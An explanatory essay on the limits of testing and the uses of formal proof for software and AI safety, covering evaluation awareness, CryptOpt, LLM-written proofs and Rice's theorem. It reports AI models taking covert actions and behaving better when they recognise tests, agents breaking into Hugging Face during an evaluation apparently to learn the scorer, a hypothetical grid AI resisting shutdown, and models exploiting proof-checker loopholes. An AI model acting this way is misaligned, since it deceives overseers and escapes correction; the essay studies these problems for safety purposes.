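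In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training against covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They taught models to reason about a set of written principles before acting. Across more than 180 test environments, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. The researchers also found that ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's abilities tends to make it more aware of being tested.

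Test results can be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of other cases. Testers will see misconduct in only 2% of tests. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave in 10% of real cases, five times as often. Testers could get the right figure by leaving out the tests the model recognised, but models don't always write down that they have noticed a test.

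Making tests more realistic helps, but clues that a scenario is a test can be hard to remove. Test scenarios often include an unusually easy chance to misbehave, a company nobody has heard of, or emails that all concern one secret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents' behavior seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

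### Hard cases that testers cannot stage

Some hard cases are too rare to turn up in random tests, as the arithmetic of failure rates showed. A designer who knows what such a case looks like can build it deliberately, as with CoinRun, where this only required moving the coin.

Other cases are too dangerous to build. Suppose an electricity company wants to know whether an AI system that runs its grid would accept being switched off when it could prevent it. A full test would give the system control of a real grid and a real way to resist. If the system did resist, the company might lose control of the grid. So the company would have to use a simulation, where the system can't do damage.

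The system may again recognise that it is being tested, this time because the simulation leaves out details of the real world. Real customers complain, equipment fails in odd ways and messages arrive about unrelated matters. Leaving these out makes the test easier to recognise, but connecting the system to the real world makes the test more dangerous. Testers can replay old records from the grid, but the records can't show how people and equipment would have responded if the system had made different decisions.

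The company could also start with a small part of the grid and give the system more control as people came to trust it. This would catch many faults while people could still correct them. But a system that controls only one substation may have good reason to accept being switched off if it predicts that resisting would fail, even if it would resist once it controlled the whole grid.

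## Mathematical proof as a fitness function

A test shows what a system does in one situation, and somebody has to be able to set up that situation. A mathematical proof works from the text of a program without running it, so it can cover every input, including those too rare to turn up in random tests. Because the program isn't running, it also can't detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

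One of the developers of Fiat Cryptography, a library of proven code that all the major web browsers use, argues that proof is the ultimate fitness function. Natural selection can take an animal's whole lifetime to reveal that it is unfit, whereas a computer can check a finished proof almost instantly, and the result holds for every situation the candidate might meet. The developer expects a search that uses this check to produce better technology faster, eventually including AI agents, and to give people better grounds for trusting it. The developer also warns that proving the wrong rule could leave people worse off than before, because they would wrongly feel safe.

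### What a proof about a program needs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a representation of the programmer's intent in a formal language. A specification for a sorting program requires that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, GenProg's program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

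A proof shows that a program meets the specification. For example, one sorting program repeatedly goes through a list, swapping neighbours that are out of order. The first pass carries the largest number to the end. The next carries the second largest to the place before it, so after k passes the k largest numbers are in their final places. A list of n numbers therefore needs at most n − 1 passes. Three passes aren't always enough for five numbers, because the two smallest may still be out of order. The program only swaps numbers, so it can't lose or add any. This argument covers infinitely many lists.

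A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In tools such as Lean and Coq (now Rocq), a person or a language model writes the steps. In others, such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints, like the statement about k passes, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest. When a check fails, the program may be wrong, or it may be correct but lack a good enough proof.

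As a score, a proof check is another needle in a haystack, because it returns only pass or fail.

### Fiat Cryptography

To open a secure connection, a browser does arithmetic on numbers of about 77 decimal digits and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, such as 2^255 − 19. A typical processor handles 64 binary digits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces and write code to handle the carries between them. To make this code fast, experts used to write it by hand for each prime and each type of processor.

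They sometimes got it wrong. Slides for a talk by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quote an exchange about OpenSSL, a widely used security library. Comments in its code wrongly claimed that certain sums could not overflow. The programmer sent a correction, and somebody found a counterexample to the correction too. If such an error affects one input in 2^64, a tester who tries a billion random inputs a second will take about 585 years on average to find it.

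Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020) describe the alternative in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*. They wrote general versions of the experts' methods, proved them correct for all primes and processor sizes, and built a compiler, also proven correct, that turns them into fast code for a particular prime and processor size. The specification for addition fits on one line: for all x and y, add(x, y) = (x + y) mod p. Google's security library adopted the code, and in 2020 they estimated that about half of the secure connections opened by browsers relied on it. In later slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, the developers said the figure was probably over 95%.

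Even this code gave wrong answers when Erbsen and colleagues first ran their version for a prime called P-256, because gcc, a standard compiler, had translated the C code incorrectly. Their proof had no error, but it covered only the C code and relied on the compiler to translate that code correctly.

### CryptOpt, step by step

The C code was also slower than the best assembly code, the low-level instructions that experts write for one type of processor. CryptOpt uses evolutionary search to close this gap. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *CryptOpt*, describe a process with five steps:

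1. Fiat Cryptography supplies a proven program. It is a plain sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations, with no loops or branches.
2. CryptOpt puts the operations in a random order that respects their dependencies, since a sum can't come before the numbers it adds. It also picks a random machine instruction for each operation. The result is slow but should be correct.
3. It makes one random change, either moving an operation to another permitted place or replacing its instruction with one that does the same job.
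4. It runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the real processor, in random order, and compares their median times. It keeps the new version unless that version is slower.
5. When the budget of 200,000 changes runs out, an equivalence checker compares the winner with the program from step 1.

This is close to the one-parent algorithm for bit strings, with running time as the score. CryptOpt's main addition is to try 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting programs, then the remaining 180,000 on the most promising one.

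The equivalence checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. If one register holds X and another holds Y, after an addition the first holds the expression X + Y. The checker rewrites every expression in a standard form, so that a + b + c and (b + c) + a become the same expression. If the two programs end with the same expression for every output, they agree on all inputs. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that the checker never passes two programs that give different outputs. Nobody has to trust the search, because a bug in it could at worst produce a program the checker rejects. The proof now extends to the assembly code, so the compiler that had mistranslated the P-256 code no longer has to be trusted either.

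On ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with gcc and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. It was slightly slower than gcc's code on multiplication for two of the largest primes. In complete cryptographic operations, it roughly matched the speed of OpenSSL's code, which experts had spent a long time writing by hand.

Kuepper and colleagues also tried STOKE, an older optimizer that combines correctness and speed in a single score, so its search can pass through incorrect programs. In more than three days, it failed to produce a correct function from scratch. When they gave it compiled code to improve, it mostly ran out of time or produced code with errors. Its one success was 73% slower than CryptOpt's version. These functions have hundreds of instructions, and STOKE's designers intended it for much shorter ones, so the comparison doesn't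 isolate the effect of the scoring.

### What the proof contributed to the search

A complete check of correctness did not make search unnecessary for CryptOpt. The program from step 1 was already proven correct, and CryptOpt still searched for faster versions of it. All its candidates were supposed to be correct, so a correctness score would have rated them equally, and the search had to compare their running times instead.

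Strictly speaking, proof was a final check here rather than the fitness function. One reason to leave it to the end is the time it can take. Checking one program took between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes, depending on the function. At five minutes each, checking all 200,000 changes would have taken about two years.

The inspection changed what people know about the winner, though only in some respects:

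| What the user wants | Evidence for it | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Machine-checked proof | Every input |
| No changes to other data in memory | Machine-checked proof | Every input |
| No secrets leaking through running time | An argument that the permitted changes can't cause a leak | Every input, but outside the proven theorem |
| Speed | Timing | The runs measured on one processor |

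The optimizer's curse still applies to speed, since a lucky measurement can rank a slower program above a faster one. An incorrect program can't reach a browser this way, because each program must be proved correct.

A language model could replace the random procedure that proposes changes, because the checker doesn't depend on where a program came from. But this would require a more capable checker. Kuepper and colleagues designed theirs for their mutations, and it rejects any program containing a jump instruction, even a correct one.

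### Language models that write the proofs

Proofs about software used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted them. Bursuc and colleagues tested how much of this work language models could do. They collected 12,504 specifications and asked nine models to write programs together with proofs. The models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

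*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how CryptoProver, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, verified a cryptographic library in production use. People supplied the specifications for the library's public functions. The agent wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for about $467, without changing the library's executable code. Verus then reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The agent wrote one false intermediate specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample showed the error.

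The counterexample worked because the false statement had to fit between other, fixed statements. A mistake at the top, in what people supplied, would have had nothing above it to conflict with. The same is true of a mistake in the trusted library's 48 axioms, which the proof assumes.

### When the specification is wrong

Models that write proofs can also exploit loopholes. Bursuc and colleagues blocked attempts to switch off the proof checker or to replace the specification with one that is always true. They then inspected a random sample of the successes. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had mistranslated from another language. These proofs were valid but did not prove what the original task required.

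Some weak specifications are easy to spot. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of asserting that a list's length is at least zero, which is true whether or not the program works. Others look sensible but omit a frame condition, which states what a program must not change. *LiveFMBench* (2026) lists this omission among the subtle errors that can invalidate a verification. Without a frame condition, a program could sort one list, erase another and still meet its specification.

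This is a formal version of Lehman's vase example. CryptOpt's theorem includes a frame condition, which requires all other memory to stay unchanged. The condition takes only one line because memory is a known set of numbered cells. A similar condition for an office would be harder to write because there is no complete list of what the office contains.

A specification can also copy the mistakes of the program it is meant to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with solutions to programming-contest problems. One problem starts with a single cell and repeatedly adds every cell that shares a side with the shape, then asks for the number of cells at stage n. The program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is right. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2n(n −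 1) + 1, and the proof went through at once. It would also have gone through if the program had used a wrong formula and the model had copied it. Given the problem as well, the model specified how the count grows from one stage to the next. This was closer to the intention, but the solver couldn't complete the proof.

They then gave three models 903 wrong programs, each with its problem description, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. If a specification is faithful to the description, the proof should fail. They could confirm that a model's specification was faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Between 4% and 9% of the programs passed, depending on the model, more often because the specification repeated the program's mistake than because it was too weak. The true share of faithful specifications may be higher, because many of GPT-5.5's were too complicated to classify.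 The models also ran with their reasoning mode off.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes a chain from requirement to specification to code to verification, in which a model relies on its own specification throughout. A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but no proof checker can confirm that the specification matches the requirement, because the requirement is in ordinary language. One remedy is to test the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) builds on earlier work that judged specifications by whether they hold on valid tests and reject faulty behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues classified their specifications with up to 40 test cases each. A specification that passes such tests may still be wrong on cases they don't cover, just as tested code may be.

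Proof still helps, because a specification can be much easier to judge than the program. Anybody can read the line about addition modulo p, but most experts can't judge hundreds of assembly instructions. The advantage shrinks when the specification is as long as the program or repeats it.

### From programs to AI systems

Researchers can already prove some properties of small neural networks. A common type of unit passes its input on if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. For example, a designer might want to prove that a tiny network with the output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never exceeds 1.5 when its input x is between 0 and 2. A quick method tracks the range of each part. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that the output lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't rule out values above 1.5. Treating the second unit's two states separately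 proves the limit. When that unit gives zero, the output is x, which is at most 1. When it gives a positive value, the output is exactly 1.

Each unit can double the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 such units, made for an experimental system that keeps aircraft from colliding. That allows up to 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90, but their method could skip nearly all of them. The properties they checked were narrow, such as a limit on a single output when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. For image classifiers, a typical theorem is that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can't change its label, which doesn't show that the label is right.

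Large language models have billions of weights, so even narrow theorems about them are hard to prove. Specifying what to prove is a bigger obstacle, because a model's inputs and outputs are numbers that stand for text, and nobody knows how to define honest advice as a condition on those numbers.

A designer can instead prove something about the ordinary software around the network. Suppose the electricity company puts a filter between its AI system and the grid to block any command that would overload a power line. A proof about the filter would cover every command the network could issue, even if the network behaves well only when it recognises a test. But the filter calculates the load from a model of the grid. If an engineer has entered too high a capacity for a line, the filter can let through a command that burns out the line, even though the proof is valid.

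Supporters of proof-based guarantees accept that they need such models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general programme that requires a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the system against both. Supporters expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving, and CryptoProver's 11.4 hours make the proving part more credible than it was in 2024. They also value proofs because a rival company or a regulator can recheck one without trusting whoever wrote it.

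Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. Nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, that is accurate enough to prove an AI system harmless to it. This objection seems right for general-purpose AI systems today, and faster theorem proving doesn't answer it. The objection is much weaker against proofs about filters, access controls and cryptography, which mostly require modeling other software.

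### Rice's theorem

Some people argue that a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 means nobody could prove an advanced AI system safe, even with a perfect specification. They conclude that developers would have to evolve safe systems and test them, the way breeders produced dogs that aren't aggressive.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose we had such a procedure for sorting. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then sorts its list. The new program sorts every list if P eventually stops, and never reaches the sorting if P runs forever. We could therefore use the procedure to decide whether P stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure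 can do this for every program.

But a designer only needs a proof about the program she means to use, and she can choose one that makes the proof easy. The argument about k passes is still a valid proof that a sorting program works, despite Rice's theorem. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is also impossible in general, but CryptOpt's checker works because the programs it compares have no loops or branches. The theorem does imply that any checker that always gives an answer and never passes a bad program will reject some good ones. This is acceptable in a search, which can propose another program.

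The argument also applies to machines that rewrite themselves. A designer who wants a machine never to shut itself down can leave out the off switch, but the machine might add one. She can forbid that change, but the machine might remove the ban, and so on without end. The regress stops if the machine accepts only changes that come with a proof that the new version will stay on and will apply the same rule to its own changes. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the machine can reject any change it can't prove safe, though it may have to reject useful repairs too. A separate difficulty, which comes from a theorem of Martin Löb's, is getting a system to accept proofs by a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on self-modifying AI is largely about this difficulty.

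Rice's theorem also applies to programs that are evolved and tested. If some routine of tests could always correctly determine whether an evolved program sorts every list, it would be the procedure Rice showed to be impossible. Dog breeders have to rely on watching their dogs because they have no source code to reason about, but a developer who has the code can both test it and try to prove something about it.
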